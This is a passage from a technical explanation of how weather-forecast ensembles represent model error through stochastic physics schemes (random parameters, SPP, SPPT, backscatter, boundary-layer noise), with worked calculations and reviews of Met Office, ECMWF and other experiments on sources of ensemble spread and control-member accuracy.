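where p₀ is the parameter's default value. The scheme also keeps p within a range that specialists consider plausible. Take a multiplier for the fall speed of snow, with a default of 1.0 and a range from 0.5 to 1.5. If its present value is 1.20, φ is 0.99 and the random step is −0.03, the new value is 1.0 + 0.198 − 0.03 = 1.168. Snow in that member now falls about 17% faster than in the unperturbed model, instead of 20%.

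The Met Office first used RP in its global ensemble, where the parameters changed every three hours by up to a third of their range. In the example, that could take the multiplier from 1.20 to 0.87 in one jump. McCabe, Swinbank and colleagues adapted the scheme for MOGREPS-UK in *Representing model error in the Met Office convection permitting ensemble prediction system*. They made smaller changes every five minutes, so that the parameters drift smoothly. The parameters they vary affect cloud formation, the rate of rain, turbulent mixing, and the mixing of air from above into the boundary layer, which is the air next to the ground.

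Two of the parameters were chosen specifically for fog. The first affects how quickly fog droplets settle near the ground, and therefore when the fog clears. The second controls how strongly changes of wind with height draw drier air into the top of the boundary layer. The model had a known tendency to lift fog wrongly into a layer of low cloud, and varying this second parameter makes that error more likely in some members than in others.

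McCabe and colleagues considered SPPT, which might have produced more spread, but preferred RP because it targets processes that forecasters and model developers already regard as uncertain. They acknowledge that the choice of parameters and ranges can be subjective, and that RP needs updating whenever the parametrizations change.

In the traditional form of RP, each parameter has a single value across the whole domain at any moment. Stochastically perturbed parametrizations, or SPP, give each parameter a random pattern that varies in space as well as time. A common formula is

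p = p₀ × exp(ψ)

where ψ is a random pattern with an autoregressive update like that of r. A ψ of 0.3 multiplies the parameter by 1.35, a ψ of −0.3 multiplies it by 0.74, and no value can make it negative. Snow might therefore fall faster than normal over Scotland and slower than normal over Wales in the same member. Each parameter can have its own independent pattern, so errors in radiation and turbulence no longer have to rise and fall together.

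The perturbation enters before the parametrization does its calculation, so the results remain consistent with one another. If a changed parameter turns more cloud water into rain, the microphysics scheme removes that water from the cloud. Lang, Lock and colleagues (2021) designed the ECMWF version to preserve this consistency, as described in *Revision of the Stochastically Perturbed Parametrisations model uncertainty scheme*. Changing a parameter can also start a process that would not otherwise occur. For example, a lower humidity threshold for cloud produces cloud where the default value gives none and SPPT would have nothing to multiply.

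Both parameter methods can produce only the errors that the existing formulas can represent, a limitation that Tsyrulnikov and colleagues raise about SPP. If a parametrization omits a process, no choice of parameters will supply it. The parameter ranges are also hard to justify objectively, because some parameters correspond to nothing in nature. Turbulence schemes, for instance, use a diffusion coefficient that nobody can measure in the air, because it exists only as part of the approximation.

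### Returning lost energy to the wind

Stochastic kinetic energy backscatter schemes return, in random places, a small fraction of the kinetic energy that the simulated wind loses when models smooth out motions close to the size of the grid. Models do this partly to keep the calculation stable. In the real atmosphere, some of the energy in these small motions would feed larger ones.

The model estimates the rate D at which it loses kinetic energy at each place. It then generates a random pattern, correlated in space and time, and scales it to return a chosen fraction b of the lost energy. Energy depends on the square of wind speed, so the wind perturbation is proportional to √(bD). The model adds the perturbation to the streamfunction, a field whose contours show the direction of the swirling part of the wind. This creates or strengthens eddies without directly forcing air to converge or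 spread apart. Some versions also perturb temperature.

Berner and colleagues report that backscatter tends to have the most effect above the boundary layer and along the tracks of mid-latitude storms. SPPT is most active near the surface and in the tropics, where the physics tendencies are large, so a centre may use both. Backscatter can change the wind even where the parametrizations are inactive, but it is hard to calibrate. Developers usually estimate the returned energy by averaging high-resolution simulations onto a coarser grid, and Berner and colleagues cite criticism that some choices in this procedure are arbitrary.

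### Noise scaled to the number of thermals

Developers choose the size of the noise in most of these schemes. Clark, Halliwell and Flack (2021), in *A Physically Based Stochastic Boundary Layer Perturbation Scheme. Part I*, instead calculate it from the thermals that the grid cannot resolve. They assume that the boundary-layer parametrization gives the correct average heating, and represent only the variation caused by random differences in the number of thermals.

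The calculation starts with the depth h of the boundary layer and the turnover time t, which is roughly how long a thermal takes to rise through it. In their example of strong daytime heating, the layer is 1,000 metres deep, air rises at about 2.2 metres per second and t is about 460 seconds. Each thermal influences an area of about h², here one square kilometre. The average number of new thermals in a block of area A during a time step is therefore

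λ = (A / h²) × (Δt / t)

The scheme draws the actual number n from a Poisson distribution with mean λ and calculates the relative surplus or shortfall, ε = n/λ − 1. Heat from a thermal arrives over several minutes, so an autoregressive update spreads out the effect:

f(new) = μ × f(old) + (1 − μ) × ε, with μ = 1 − Δt/t

The model then multiplies the boundary-layer tendencies of temperature, moisture and wind by 1 + f. (The full formula for μ includes a tuning constant of about one.)

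For a single 2.2 km grid box and a time step of 100 seconds, λ is about 1 and μ is 0.78. If f starts at zero and three thermals form instead of the expected one, ε is 2 and f rises to 0.43, so the boundary layer warms 43% faster than average. If no thermals form in the next step, ε is −1 and f falls to 0.12.

Models poorly represent features only one grid length wide, so the scheme uses the same random number across a block of grid boxes. A five-by-five block averages about 26 new thermals per step. The typical size of f then falls from about 35% to 7%, because random surpluses and shortfalls partly cancel over the larger area. Since the amplitude adjusts to the area, developers don't have to retune the noise when they change the grid spacing or block size, as they would with a fixed amplitude.

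Clark and colleagues' scheme still multiplies an existing tendency, so it has little effect on a calm night with hardly any turbulence. It also conserves energy only on average, because it changes the heating of the air without changing the heat that leaves the ground. In two case studies of severe storms, Flack and colleagues (2021) found in *A Physically Based Stochastic Boundary Layer Perturbation Scheme. Part II* that the noise mainly moved showers around at random and left the total rainfall over the domain almost unchanged.

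Adrian Lock of the Met Office had already developed a simpler scheme, which was running in both the UKV and MOGREPS-UK by 2016. It multiplies a random number between −1 and 1 by the typical temperature difference in thermals, with a fixed memory of ten minutes. The noise has the same amplitude whatever the size of the block, and Clark and colleagues estimate that it is many times larger than the noise in their own scheme. The Met Office introduced these perturbations to make showers start earlier in the day, so it used them in the UKV too, even though the UKV does not need spread.

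### Random physics or a different model for each member

Instead of making random changes, a centre can give each member its own fixed physics. One member might use a different microphysics scheme from the others, or the same scheme with a different fall speed for snow throughout every forecast. The members can then use formulas with different structures, a kind of difference that changing parameters could not reproduce. However, Berner and colleagues point out that such an ensemble is a collection of different models, each with its own climate.

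Suppose rain forms too readily in the scheme assigned to member 3. Over a year, member 3 will be wetter than the others, so heavy rain in that member is weaker evidence of a downpour than heavy rain in a drier one. Counting every member equally would give misleading probabilities. Under RP or SPP, rain may form readily in member 3 today and less readily tomorrow. Over many forecasts, all the perturbed members have the same distribution of parameter values and therefore the same climate. This holds even if a parameter hardly changes during a single forecast, as long as its starting value does not depend on the member's number. The perturbed members' climate may still differ from that of the control, which always uses the default values.

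Clark and colleagues warn that developers of fixed multi-physics ensembles may increase the spread simply by including worse parametrizations, unless they consider how well each version performs.

| Method | What it changes | Energy and water | Climates of the perturbed members | Main choices for developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPPT | Combined physics tendency | Not conserved locally | Same | Size, width and duration of the random pattern |
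| RP | Parameters, usually across the whole domain | Conserved as well as in the unperturbed physics | Same | Parameters, ranges and rate of change |
| SPP | Parameters, varying from place to place | Conserved as well as in the unperturbed physics | Same | Parameters, ranges and random patterns |
| Backscatter | Wind, sometimes temperature | Adds kinetic energy deliberately | Same | Fraction of lost energy returned |
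| Clark and colleagues' boundary-layer scheme | Boundary-layer tendencies | Energy conserved only on average | Same | Block size and length of memory |
| Fixed multi-physics | Parametrizations or parameter values, permanently | Depends on each version | Different | Versions to include |

Tuning makes it difficult to judge whether a scheme represents real model error. Berner and colleagues say that developers of SPPT and backscatter usually increase the amplitude until the ensemble is no longer badly underspread. Because they choose the amplitude to make spread match error, a good match does not show that the perturbations resemble the model's actual errors. The perturbations may be compensating for too little variety in the starting states. Clark and colleagues' scheme has a firmer physical basis for its amplitude, but the scheme covers only one source of uncertainty, and they do not expect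 it to account for all of the forecast error.

### What ECMWF and the Met Office now use

ECMWF used SPPT from 1998 until 12 November 2024, when SPP replaced it in all of the centre's ensembles. SPPT had done much to increase the ensembles' spread and skill, according to Leutbecher, Lang and colleagues (2024) in *Improving the physical consistency of ensemble forecasts by using SPP*. SPP perturbs the radiation, vertical mixing, cloud and convection parametrizations. The main benefits ECMWF lists in *IFS upgrade improves near surface wind and temperature forecasts* include local conservation of moisture and energy, and better probability forecasts of temperature and wind near the ground.

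SPP also produced too much spread in the wind near the surface because its perturbations, though they conserve energy and water, were too large. Flemming, English and Pappenberger (2026) also report, in *Recent progress and outlook for the ECMWF Integrated Forecasting System*, that ECMWF revised the SPP configuration in the May 2026 upgrade to reduce the spread in 10-metre wind.

MOGREPS-UK has used RP since March 2016. The Met Office's list of changes for the January 2026 upgrade includes "new stochastic perturbations for ensemble forecasts" but does not explain them. They are most likely an extended set of random parameters that Bush, Flack and colleagues (2025) describe in *The third Met Office Unified Model–JULES Regional Atmosphere and Land Configuration, RAL3*. The team tested the new parameters in an 18-member copy of MOGREPS-UK with RAL3, the package of parametrizations that the upgrade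 introduced. The random perturbations near the edges of the domain, by contrast, are meant to help spin-up.

The new parameters were necessary because RAL3 replaced the microphysics scheme, and the microphysics parameters that RP had been varying no longer had any effect. This was the maintenance problem that McCabe and colleagues had described. In the first trials only the boundary-layer parameters still varied, and the ensemble lost spread in wind and in summer temperature. The developers then added parameters for the new schemes, including:

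- the fall speeds of ice and snow
- the overlap between liquid and ice in mixed clouds
- the number of droplets near the ground.

These had about the same effect as the old microphysics parameters, which was too small. The team then turned to the land surface, where the previous package had made little difference. They varied surface roughness, the leaf area of plants, the fraction of sunlight that the ground reflects and the drag caused by hills. Together, all the new parameters increased the spread substantially but hardly changed the ensemble's error.

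RAL3 also switched off Lock's boundary-layer perturbations. In five-year simulations with the previous package, summer rain over the UK peaked around midday, whereas radar showed a peak in the middle to late afternoon. The peak came two to three hours later with RAL3, and Bush and colleagues attribute part of the improvement to removing the perturbations. Showers were also better organised later in the day. But removing the perturbations from a test version that still had the old microphysics made the forecasts worse, so the perturbations had probably been compensating for a fault elsewhere in the model.

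## Experiments that switch each source of spread on and off

The members of an operational ensemble differ in starting state, boundary conditions and physics, so their spread doesn't show how much each difference contributes. To find out, researchers repeat the same forecasts with some of the perturbations removed. To test the physics, they give every member the control's starting state and boundary conditions and vary only the physics. A second ensemble varies only the starting state, and a third varies only the boundary conditions.

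The members of the physics-only ensemble differ only in their physics perturbations, so those perturbations must have caused any spread between them. This conclusion applies only within the model, and the amount of spread depends on the chosen size of the perturbations, since larger ones would usually give more. Only observations can show whether the perturbations are as large as the real uncertainties.

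Some researchers instead start with an ensemble that already has perturbed starting states and add one more source of spread. Others run every combination of starting state and random physics, which takes far more computing. Twelve starting states and twelve versions of the random physics, for example, require 144 forecasts.

### Measuring spread at different scales

The simplest measure of spread is the standard deviation across members at each grid point, averaged over the domain. It works well for temperature but can mislead for rain. If two members have the same small shower 10 km apart, the showers don't overlap, so the measured spread is the same as if they were 100 km apart.

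Dey, Leoncini and colleagues (2014), in *A Spatial View of Ensemble Spread in Convection Permitting Ensembles*, use the fractions skill score to tell these situations apart. They centre a square on each grid point and calculate the fraction of the square where rain exceeds a threshold, once for each member. If A and B are the fractions in two members, the score is

FSS = 1 − Σ(A − B)² / (ΣA² + ΣB²)

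where the sums run over all grid points. A score of 1 means that the two patterns match and 0 means that they do not overlap. For a small shower displaced by 10 km, the score is 0 at the grid scale and reaches 0.5 when the squares are about 20 km wide, twice the displacement. Dey and colleagues treat 0.5 as the lowest useful level of agreement. They average the score over all pairs of members, because the control's shower may lie at the edge of the group and comparisons with the control alone would then misjudge the spread.

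In their 2.2 km forecasts for 23 April 2011, when storms formed ahead of a front, the squares had to be between 50 and 500 km wide to reach that level, depending on the hour. The members agreed least when the storms were most active. They agreed better on the position of the rain when a front moved in, although it entered the domain earlier in every member than on radar. An experiment can therefore rank the sources of spread differently at different scales and at different times of day.

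### Why the contributions do not add up

Suppose that perturbed starting states alone give a spread of 1.0 mm and random physics alone gives 0.4 mm. If they act independently, their variances (the squares of the spreads) add, so the full ensemble has a spread of √(1.0² + 0.4²) = 1.08 mm, rather than 1.4 mm. Adding random physics to the perturbed starting states would therefore increase the spread by only 8%, even though random physics gives 0.4 mm on its own.

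In a forecast of storms, the sources usually affect one another as well. Suppose that four runs give these rainfall totals:

| | Unperturbed physics | Perturbed physics |
|---|---|---|
| Control's starting state | 2 mm | 4 mm |
| Perturbed starting state | 6 mm | 16 mm |

The same change in physics adds 2 mm of rain in the control's drier air but 10 mm in the perturbed starting state's moister air. The control gives 2 mm, changing only the physics gives 4 mm, changing only the starting state gives 6 mm, and changing both gives 16 mm. Comparing each single change with the control gives variances of 1 mm² for the physics and 4 mm² for the starting state (dividing by the number of runs). These add up to 5 mm², but the variance of all four runs is 29 mm².

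With all four runs, the researcher can separate the contributions. The two starting states average 3 and 11 mm, which gives a variance of 16. The two versions of the physics average 4 and 10 mm, which gives a variance of 9. The remaining 4 of the total variance is the interaction, which exists only because the effect of each source depends on the other.

The full ensemble can also have less spread than the separate contributions add up to. Once two members have storms in unrelated places, another perturbation may move the storms but cannot make their positions any less related.

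*Decomposing Ensemble Spread in Lorenz '96 With Learned Stochastic Parameterizations* (Kühbacher, Crommelin and Kilbertus, 2026) separates the sources of spread in a system simple enough to run many thousands of times. In this study, the system is a ring of eight slow variables, each linked to 32 fast ones. The complete system represents the real atmosphere. The forecast model contains only the slow variables and estimates the effect of the fast ones with a formula, as a weather model does with its parametrizations. The team chose 300 states, gave each one 20 slightly different starting points, and ran every starting point with 20 different random sequences, for a total of 120,000 forecasts with each stochastic scheme.

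Perturbed starting states produced most of the early spread unless the noise was persistent, with each random value close to the one before. Persistent noise keeps pushing a run in the same direction, so its effects accumulate. The interaction between the perturbed starting states and the noise was present with every stochastic scheme and later became the largest part of the spread. Stochastic physics made the ensemble reach its final spread sooner but did not increase that spread, which depends on the natural variability of the system.

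The schemes with persistent noise also had spread closest to the size of their errors, although every ensemble became more overconfident between the first and second lead times the team checked. One scheme varied the coefficients of the formula within their statistical uncertainty. The team had fitted them to so much data that this uncertainty was tiny, so the scheme produced hardly any early spread. Even with well-known coefficients, the formula still omitted the variability of the fast variables. The noise in SPPT and RP persists over time, as it did in the schemes that worked well here, but Kühbacher and colleagues caution that their numbers may not apply to weather models. The system is also a ring with no edges, so it cannot be used to test boundary perturbations.

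### The Met Office's tests of all three sources

The Met Office ran the one-source-at-a-time design with MOGREPS-UK, after its forecasters had named lack of spread as a top priority for development. Webster lists the four ensembles:

| Ensemble | Starting state | Boundary data | Stochastic physics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | Perturbed | Perturbed | On |
| Starting state only | Perturbed | Control's | Off |
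| Boundaries only | Control's | Perturbed | Off |
| Physics only | Control's | Control's | On |

In the initial results, starting-state perturbations had the largest effect early in the forecast. Their effect declined after 12 hours, but they still produced more spread than the boundaries until about 30 hours. The effect of the boundaries grew steadily. Stochastic physics, here the random parameter scheme, generated 30 to 40% of the full ensemble's spread.

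If those percentages refer to standard deviations, and the physics acts independently of the other sources, the physics accounts for only 9 to 16% of the variance. Switching it off in the full ensemble would then reduce the spread by about 5 to 8%. The scheme can therefore produce visible differences on its own but do little to correct an underspread ensemble.

The changeover at 30 hours is close to the time that air moving at 20 m/s takes to cross the whole MOGREPS-UK domain, and a little later than the 24 hours that Gainford gives as typical for domains of this size. Clark and colleagues review other experiments in which boundary uncertainty made the differences between members grow steadily, because new boundary data kept arriving. Changes to the physics mattered most while storms were starting and developing.

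In the full ensemble, each member normally takes its starting perturbation and its boundary data from the same global forecast. In the starting-state experiment, every member receives the control's boundary data, so the weather inside the domain no longer matches the weather coming in. This mismatch may add spread or pull the members back together, so the measured contributions are approximate even as a description of the model's behaviour.

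Webster also reports that the spread of the Met Office's convection-permitting ensembles did not obviously improve when the Met Office changed how its global ensemble generates perturbations. In a five-day forecast of heavy rain over Indonesia, 18-member ensembles on 4.5 km and 8.8 km grids differed much less from each other than the members within each ensemble did. Webster attributes the differences between members to their starting states and asks whether the best way to improve the regional spread is to improve the global ensemble. The Indonesian result comes from one forecast in the deep tropics, where large-scale weather behaves differently than it does in a British winter.

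### What changing the parameters adds

Baker, Rudd and colleagues (2014), in *Representation of model error in a convective-scale ensemble prediction system*, tested the random parameter scheme in more detail on a single case, a six-hour forecast of rain from a cold front on 20 September 2011. Their experimental ensemble had 24 members on a 1.5 km grid, covering a domain of about 540 by 430 km over southern Britain. Interviews with Met Office specialists had produced a list of about 50 uncertain parameters, and the team varied 16 of them, including the rate at which ice falls and the strength of turbulent mixing.

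The experiment used seven ensembles. One had perturbed starting states and boundary data but the same parameters in every member. Three added parameter differences between members to those perturbations, and three varied only the parameters. Within each group of three, one ensemble kept each member's parameters fixed throughout the forecast, one changed them every 30 minutes, and one changed them every hour.

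Parameter changes alone gave much less spread than the perturbed starting states and boundaries. But they gave much more spread alone than they added to the other perturbations, as one would expect if the variances add rather than the spreads. By the last hour or so, the combined ensembles had about 30% more spread in temperature near the ground than the ensemble without parameter changes. The spread in relative humidity was 15 to 20% larger, and the spread in wind was slightly larger.

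The spread in hourly rainfall fell slightly when Baker and colleagues added parameter changes. Adding an independent source of variance cannot reduce the total, so the parameter changes must have altered how the other perturbations affected the rain. They suggest that the spread fell because the band of rain was narrower in most members, so the members could disagree over less of the domain.

Changing the parameters during the forecast gave no more spread than setting them once at the start, and it caused small jumps in wind and rain at each change. The ensembles with parameter changes forecast temperature and humidity better than the ensemble without them, especially after the first two or three hours. Their rain forecasts were better for the first hour or two and then worse. The team thought that the altered physics inside the domain might be inconsistent with boundary data from a model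 without those alterations, but could not confirm this from one case.

Radar showed two separate bands of rain in the domain, but no member of any of the seven ensembles had both. No member of the driving ensemble had the second band either. Changing the parameters could not add a feature that was probably missing from the weather entering the domain.

The team repeated the runs with different random numbers and got similar results, so the original results were not due to a chance draw of the parameters. They could still be specific to that afternoon's weather. Baker and colleagues expected the rain parameters to matter more on a day of convective showers.

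McCabe and colleagues had more success with fog, for which they had deliberately chosen some of the parameters. They compared the 12-member version of MOGREPS-UK with and without the random parameter scheme. The number of foggy grid points varied more between members when the scheme was on. In a 19-hour forecast for the night of 11–12 December, the scheme lowered overconfident fog probabilities. In an eight-hour forecast for a night in January, the ensemble with the scheme gave some chance of fog in places where fog formed but the ensemble without it had missed it.

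The team's month-long trial is better evidence of the scheme's usual effect than individual nights, which a researcher can pick to suit the scheme. Over the month, forecasts of visibility and cloud base improved, but the spread in surface wind and temperature increased only a little and the ensemble remained underspread. Webster points out that most of the parameters were chosen to maximise spread in fog and are not the best ones for deep convection. The small effect on other weather may therefore come from the choice of parameters rather than the method of varying them.

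Fixed differences in physics also had a limited effect in Dey and colleagues' April case. They ran each of eight members in five versions, which differed in their time step, in their treatment of soft hail, or in whether they included a restricted convection scheme. The intensity of the heaviest rain varied less among the five versions of a member than it did among the members. The team chose these versions as plausible alternatives to demonstrate its methods, not to cover the full range of model error.

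### Large-scale perturbations and storm-scale noise

*A Physically Based Stochastic Boundary Layer Perturbation Scheme. Part II* describes one of the few convection-permitting experiments to run every combination of two sources of spread. Flack's team took the 12 members of MOGREPS-UK, which differ in their starting states and boundary data, and ran each with 12 versions of the boundary-layer noise, including one with no noise. They switched off the operational random physics. The 144-member ensemble covered two events: a storm system that flooded the Cornish village of Coverack on 18 July 2017, and lines of heavy showers that reached Kent on 5 August.

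How much the noise mattered depended on the measure. The range between members in rainfall, averaged over an area 451 km square and added up over 48 hours, was:

| Event | Different starting states and boundaries | Different noise |
|---|---|---|
| Coverack | 6.8 mm | 0.5 mm |
| Kent | 1.6 mm | 0.2 mm |

By this measure, the noise was about a tenth as important as the starting states and boundaries. The team then compared hourly amounts only at points where both forecasts had rain, so that displaced showers did not affect the result. In this comparison, the noise made as much difference as the other perturbations after about 14 hours of rain in the Coverack forecast and about four hours in the Kent one. The noise therefore mainly affected how hard the rain fell at a particular place and time.

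The two kinds of perturbation also acted at different scales on these two days, so neither could have replaced the other. Noise made the members disagree mostly within neighbourhoods less than six grid points (about 13 km) wide, whereas different starting states and boundaries made them disagree over larger distances.

Noise also increased the number of extreme forecasts. None of the 12 noise-free members produced more than 50 mm in an hour anywhere in the Coverack area, but 32 of the 144 members in the larger ensemble did (22%). For Kent, the proportions were similar, at 1 of 12 (8%) and 16 of 144 (11%). Even the Coverack difference could be partly luck, because if each member had a 22% chance of such rain, 12 independent members would all miss it about one time in 20. The larger ensemble still gave a better picture of what the model could produce, but it took 12 times as much computing.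 The team got a broadly similar map of probabilities with far less computing by averaging the original 12-member probabilities over neighbouring grid points.

### How the answer depends on the weather

The large-scale weather may produce storms over a wide area, or storms may need a local trigger. Around a low, for instance, rising air keeps making the atmosphere unstable, and showers remove the instability about as fast as it forms, a state called convective equilibrium. On other days, a barrier such as a warm layer holds the air down while instability builds up, until a hill or a line of converging winds releases it.

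Flack, Gray and colleagues (2018), in *Convective-Scale Perturbation Growth across the Spectrum of Convective Regimes*, compared these types of weather with a timescale:

τ = CAPE / rate at which storms use up CAPE

CAPE is convective available potential energy, the energy a rising parcel of air could gain from the instability. If the air has 600 joules per kilogram and the storms use 300 an hour, they would use it up in two hours, so τ is two hours. Over Britain, values clearly below three hours indicate equilibrium and longer ones indicate local triggering. Many days fall between the two, so the team also looked at weather charts.

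They ran six-member ensembles of six British cases from 2012 and 2013, each for 36 hours on a 1.5 km grid. Every member had the same starting state and boundary data. The only difference was random temperature noise of up to 0.1°C, which the team added about 260 metres above the ground every 15 minutes. They then used the fractions skill score to find how long the members agreed on the location of rain at the grid scale, meaning that the score stayed above 0.5. In four of the cases, the storms formed inside the domain:

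| Case | Type of weather | Agreement at the grid scale lasted |
|---|---|---|
| 20 April 2012 | Scattered showers near a low | 13 hours |
| 12 August 2013 | Showers near a trough, with some local influence | 9 hours |
| 23 July 2013 | Organised storms, mostly without large-scale forcing | All 36 hours |
| 2 August 2013 | Storms along a line of converging winds in Cornwall | 20 hours |

When large-scale forcing controlled convection, small perturbations moved the showers. By the end of the April and 12 August forecasts, two members had rain at the same point hardly more often than by chance. When storms depended on local triggers, the perturbations changed their intensity but mostly not their location. The members typically differed on scales of about 10 km under large-scale forcing and about 1 km with local triggers.

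This is probably because a low makes conditions favourable for showers over a wide area without determining which patches of rising air will become showers. A hill or a convergence line determines where showers form, and a perturbation of a tenth of a degree is too small to move them.

Agreement on the amount of rain follows a different pattern. Flack and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which members agreed closely on total rainfall under large-scale forcing, but less closely when local triggers mattered. Changes to the physics also affected the total more in locally triggered cases. On a showery day near a low, members may therefore agree on how much rain will fall in a region but not on which towns will get it. When rain forms along a convergence line, they may agree on the location but less closely on the amount.

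In the forecast for 5 August 2013, a front crossed the country during the first 25 hours, and the members agreed closely on its position. Once the front had left the domain, only showers remained and the agreement dropped sharply. The noise and the model were the same throughout, so the change in the weather must explain the drop.

These experiments leave out uncertainty in the large-scale weather. In a full ensemble, the members may have different wind directions, which could move a convergence line or prevent it from forming. A storm system that entered the domain from the continent on 27 July 2013 had a very consistent position across the members, partly because they all received the same boundary data. Six cases are too few to define the two types of weather precisely. The squared differences in temperature doubled in 18 to 36 minutes, but these doubling times did not follow the order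 of the timescale, and both types of weather had short and long ones.

Flack and colleagues suggest that a forecasting centre might gain more from extra members when large-scale forcing controls the showers, because the showers' positions are very uncertain, and more from a finer grid when local triggers matter.

### Whether the extra spread improves the forecast

An experiment has to compare the ensembles with observations to show whether adding a source of spread improves the forecasts. Romine and colleagues made this comparison in the United States in *Representing forecast error in a convection-permitting ensemble system* (2014). Their basic ensemble took its starting states from an ensemble of data assimilations and had no other perturbations. It was skilful but underspread. They then made three more versions, adding perturbed boundary data to one, backscatter to another and SPPT to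 the third, and compared the forecasts with rainfall analyses and balloon measurements.

All three additions made the rainfall forecasts more reliable. The ensemble mean stayed about as accurate as before, but individual members became less accurate. The average squared error of the members equals the squared error of their mean plus the squared spread, so if the mean does not improve, more spread makes the average member worse. This loss is acceptable for someone who uses the probabilities, but a disadvantage for someone who looks at only one perturbed member. Because all three additions improved reliability, better reliability alone is not enough to identify which source of error was missing from the basic ensemble.

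Bouttier, Vié and colleagues (2012), in *Impact of Stochastic Physics in a Convection-Permitting Ensemble*, added SPPT to the French AROME ensemble and checked the forecasts against observations over two fortnights. Reliability improved, and the spread matched the errors better, but they traced much of the improvement in the scores to systematic changes in the model's output, even though the random perturbations averaged zero.

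Noise that averages zero can change the average weather because storms have thresholds. Suppose a shower starts when the air near the ground reaches 20.0°C and the model predicts 19.8°C. Without noise, no member has a shower. If half the members are 0.3°C warmer and half are 0.3°C cooler, the average temperature is still 19.8°C, but half the members now have showers. If the model was too dry to begin with, its forecasts will improve partly because they are wetter. Correcting the dryness directly might have brought the same improvement. *Independent perturbations for a convection permitting ensemble* (Wastl, 2019) lists both smaller biases and greater spread among the effects of SPPT.

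Comparing ensembles that differ only in whether they use SPPT does not isolate the value of spread, because SPPT can also change the average bias. Researchers could separate the two effects by removing the average bias from both ensembles before scoring them.

Other experiments compare or combine methods. *Model Uncertainty Representation in a Convection-Permitting Ensemble* (2022) compares SPP with SPPT in HarmonEPS, the ensemble of the international HIRLAM research programme. Using one system for both schemes removes differences in grid and starting states, but the result still depends on how strong the developers made each scheme's perturbations. In France, *Sensitivity of the AROME ensemble to initial and surface perturbations during HyMeX* (Bouttier, Raynaud and colleagues, 2015) tested changes to the starting states and to the model's land and sea surface. Both had a significant effect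 on the ensemble. The Met Office's 2025 trials of RAL3 also gained spread when the developers varied the surface, which is easy to overlook when an experiment divides the sources into only three groups.

Snook (2025) describes a more elaborate American design, in which several smaller ensembles use the same mix of parametrizations. Some also have perturbed starting states and boundaries, along with stochastic physics. The shared mix lets researchers see what these other perturbations add to an ensemble that already has varied physics.

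Even when the average spread matches the average error, the ensemble may have too much spread in some places and too little in others. In Baker and colleagues' frontal case, the average spread and average error for rainfall were very similar over the whole domain, but large errors were concentrated in small areas, while low spread covered much wider areas. Adding the parameter changes did not make the two patterns more alike.

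## Why the control member differs from the perturbed members

The control member has none of the perturbations that these experiments switch on and off, and it usually takes its boundary data from the control of the driving ensemble. Averaged over many forecasts, its error is normally smaller than a perturbed member's. In theory this holds even if the perturbations match the real uncertainties exactly, so a larger error does not show that a perturbed member is faulty.

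### How weather centres build the control

In MOGREPS-UK, the control starts from the UKV analysis with no perturbation added. The Met Office gives each UK member the same label as the global member that drives it (Gainford, Gray and colleagues, 2024, *Improvements in the spread–skill relationship of precipitation in a convective-scale ensemble*). The UK control therefore takes its boundary data from the global control.

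Centres elsewhere have made other choices. Frogner, Andrae and colleagues (2019), in *HarmonEPS*, describe six European ensembles with 2.5 km grids, shown here beside MOGREPS-UK:

| Ensemble | Control members | Perturbed members | Source of the control's boundary data |
|---|---|---|---|
| MOGREPS-UK | 1 | 17 | Control of the global ensemble |
| MEPS (Finland, Norway, Sweden) | 1 | 9 | ECMWF's single high-resolution forecast |
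| COMEPS (Denmark) | 1 | 24 | ECMWF's single high-resolution forecast |
| IREPS (Ireland) | 1 | 10 | ECMWF's single high-resolution forecast |
| KEPS (Netherlands) | 1 | 10 | ECMWF's single high-resolution forecast |
| RMI-EPS (Belgium) | 2 | 20 | ECMWF's ensemble |
| AEMET-gSREPS (Spain) | None | 20 | No control |

The Belgian ensemble uses two regional models, each with its own control and ten perturbed members. The Spanish ensemble combines four regional models with boundary data from five global models, and none of the 20 combinations serves as the control.

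The Nordic, Danish, Irish and Dutch systems did not need a driving ensemble. They made their boundary perturbations from older ECMWF forecasts for the same hour:

boundary data = latest forecast ± k × (one older forecast − another started six hours later or earlier)

The factor k keeps the perturbations similar in size. If the two older forecasts differ by 0.6°C and k is 1, one perturbed member receives the latest forecast plus 0.6°C and its partner receives it minus 0.6°C. The control receives the latest forecast unchanged, so its boundary data stay exactly midway between those of each pair throughout the run. In MOGREPS-UK, by contrast, the global members evolve freely, so the average of their boundary data can drift away from the control's.

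The control may also differ for reasons largely unrelated to the atmosphere's starting state. In the Nordic ensemble, it had a new surface analysis every three hours, while the perturbed members had one every six. Frogner and colleagues' scheme for perturbing the surface also typically changes soil temperature by about 1.5°C in the perturbed members, but not in the control.

Physics described as "unperturbed" can still include random numbers. McCabe and colleagues report that the Met Office used Lock's boundary-layer noise in both the single UKV forecast and the MOGREPS-UK ensemble, so the ensemble's control member probably had it too.

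### Why a perturbed member has a larger average error

Suppose that the perturbations are perfect. The true temperature y and a member's forecast x are then independent draws from the same distribution, with mean m and variance s². Suppose also that the control c lies at the mean, so c = m. The control's average squared error is

average of (y − c)² = s²

and the member's is

average of (x − y)² = average of (x − m)² + average of (y − m)² − 2 × average of (x − m)(y − m) = s² + s² − 0 = 2s²

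The last term is zero because the draws are independent, so the member's root-mean-square error is √2, or about 1.41, times the control's. Palmer and colleagues derive this result for the ensemble mean and apply it to the control at short range, when the control and the mean are nearly the same.

The control has an error only because the truth differs from the mean. A perturbed member also differs from the mean, and its perturbation is as likely to move it away from the truth as towards it. If the truth is 0.8°C above the mean, the control has an error of 0.8°C. A member 0.6°C above the mean has an error of 0.2°C, and one 0.6°C below it has an error of 1.4°C. Their squared errors average 1.00, compared with 0.64 for the control.

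The ratio changes if the control is not at the mean or the spread is wrong. A control at a distance d from the mean has an average squared error of s² + d². Its typical error is 1.12s when d is half of s, and 1.41s when d equals s. In the second case the control is no more accurate on average than a perturbed member, because it lies as far from the mean as a perturbed member typically does.

If the members have a spread of v instead of the correct spread s, their average squared error is s² + v². When v is half of s, a member's typical error is 1.12 times the control's. Members that are almost as accurate as the control may therefore be a sign that the ensemble has too little spread.

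### How often a perturbed member beats the control

A perturbed member can have a larger average error than the control and still be closer to the truth on a particular day. If x is the member's value and y is the true value, both measured relative to the control, the member is closer when |x − y| < |y|. This holds when x lies between 0 and 2y, so the member must be on the same side of the control as the truth and less than twice as far from the control.

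For a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, geometry gives the probability. Plot every possible pair of values with x along the horizontal axis and y along the vertical one. The pairs in which the member wins fill two opposite wedges between the vertical axis and the line x = 2y. Each wedge has an angle of arctan(2), or 63.4°. The pairs are equally likely to lie in any direction from the centre, so the probability is the wedges' share of the full circle:

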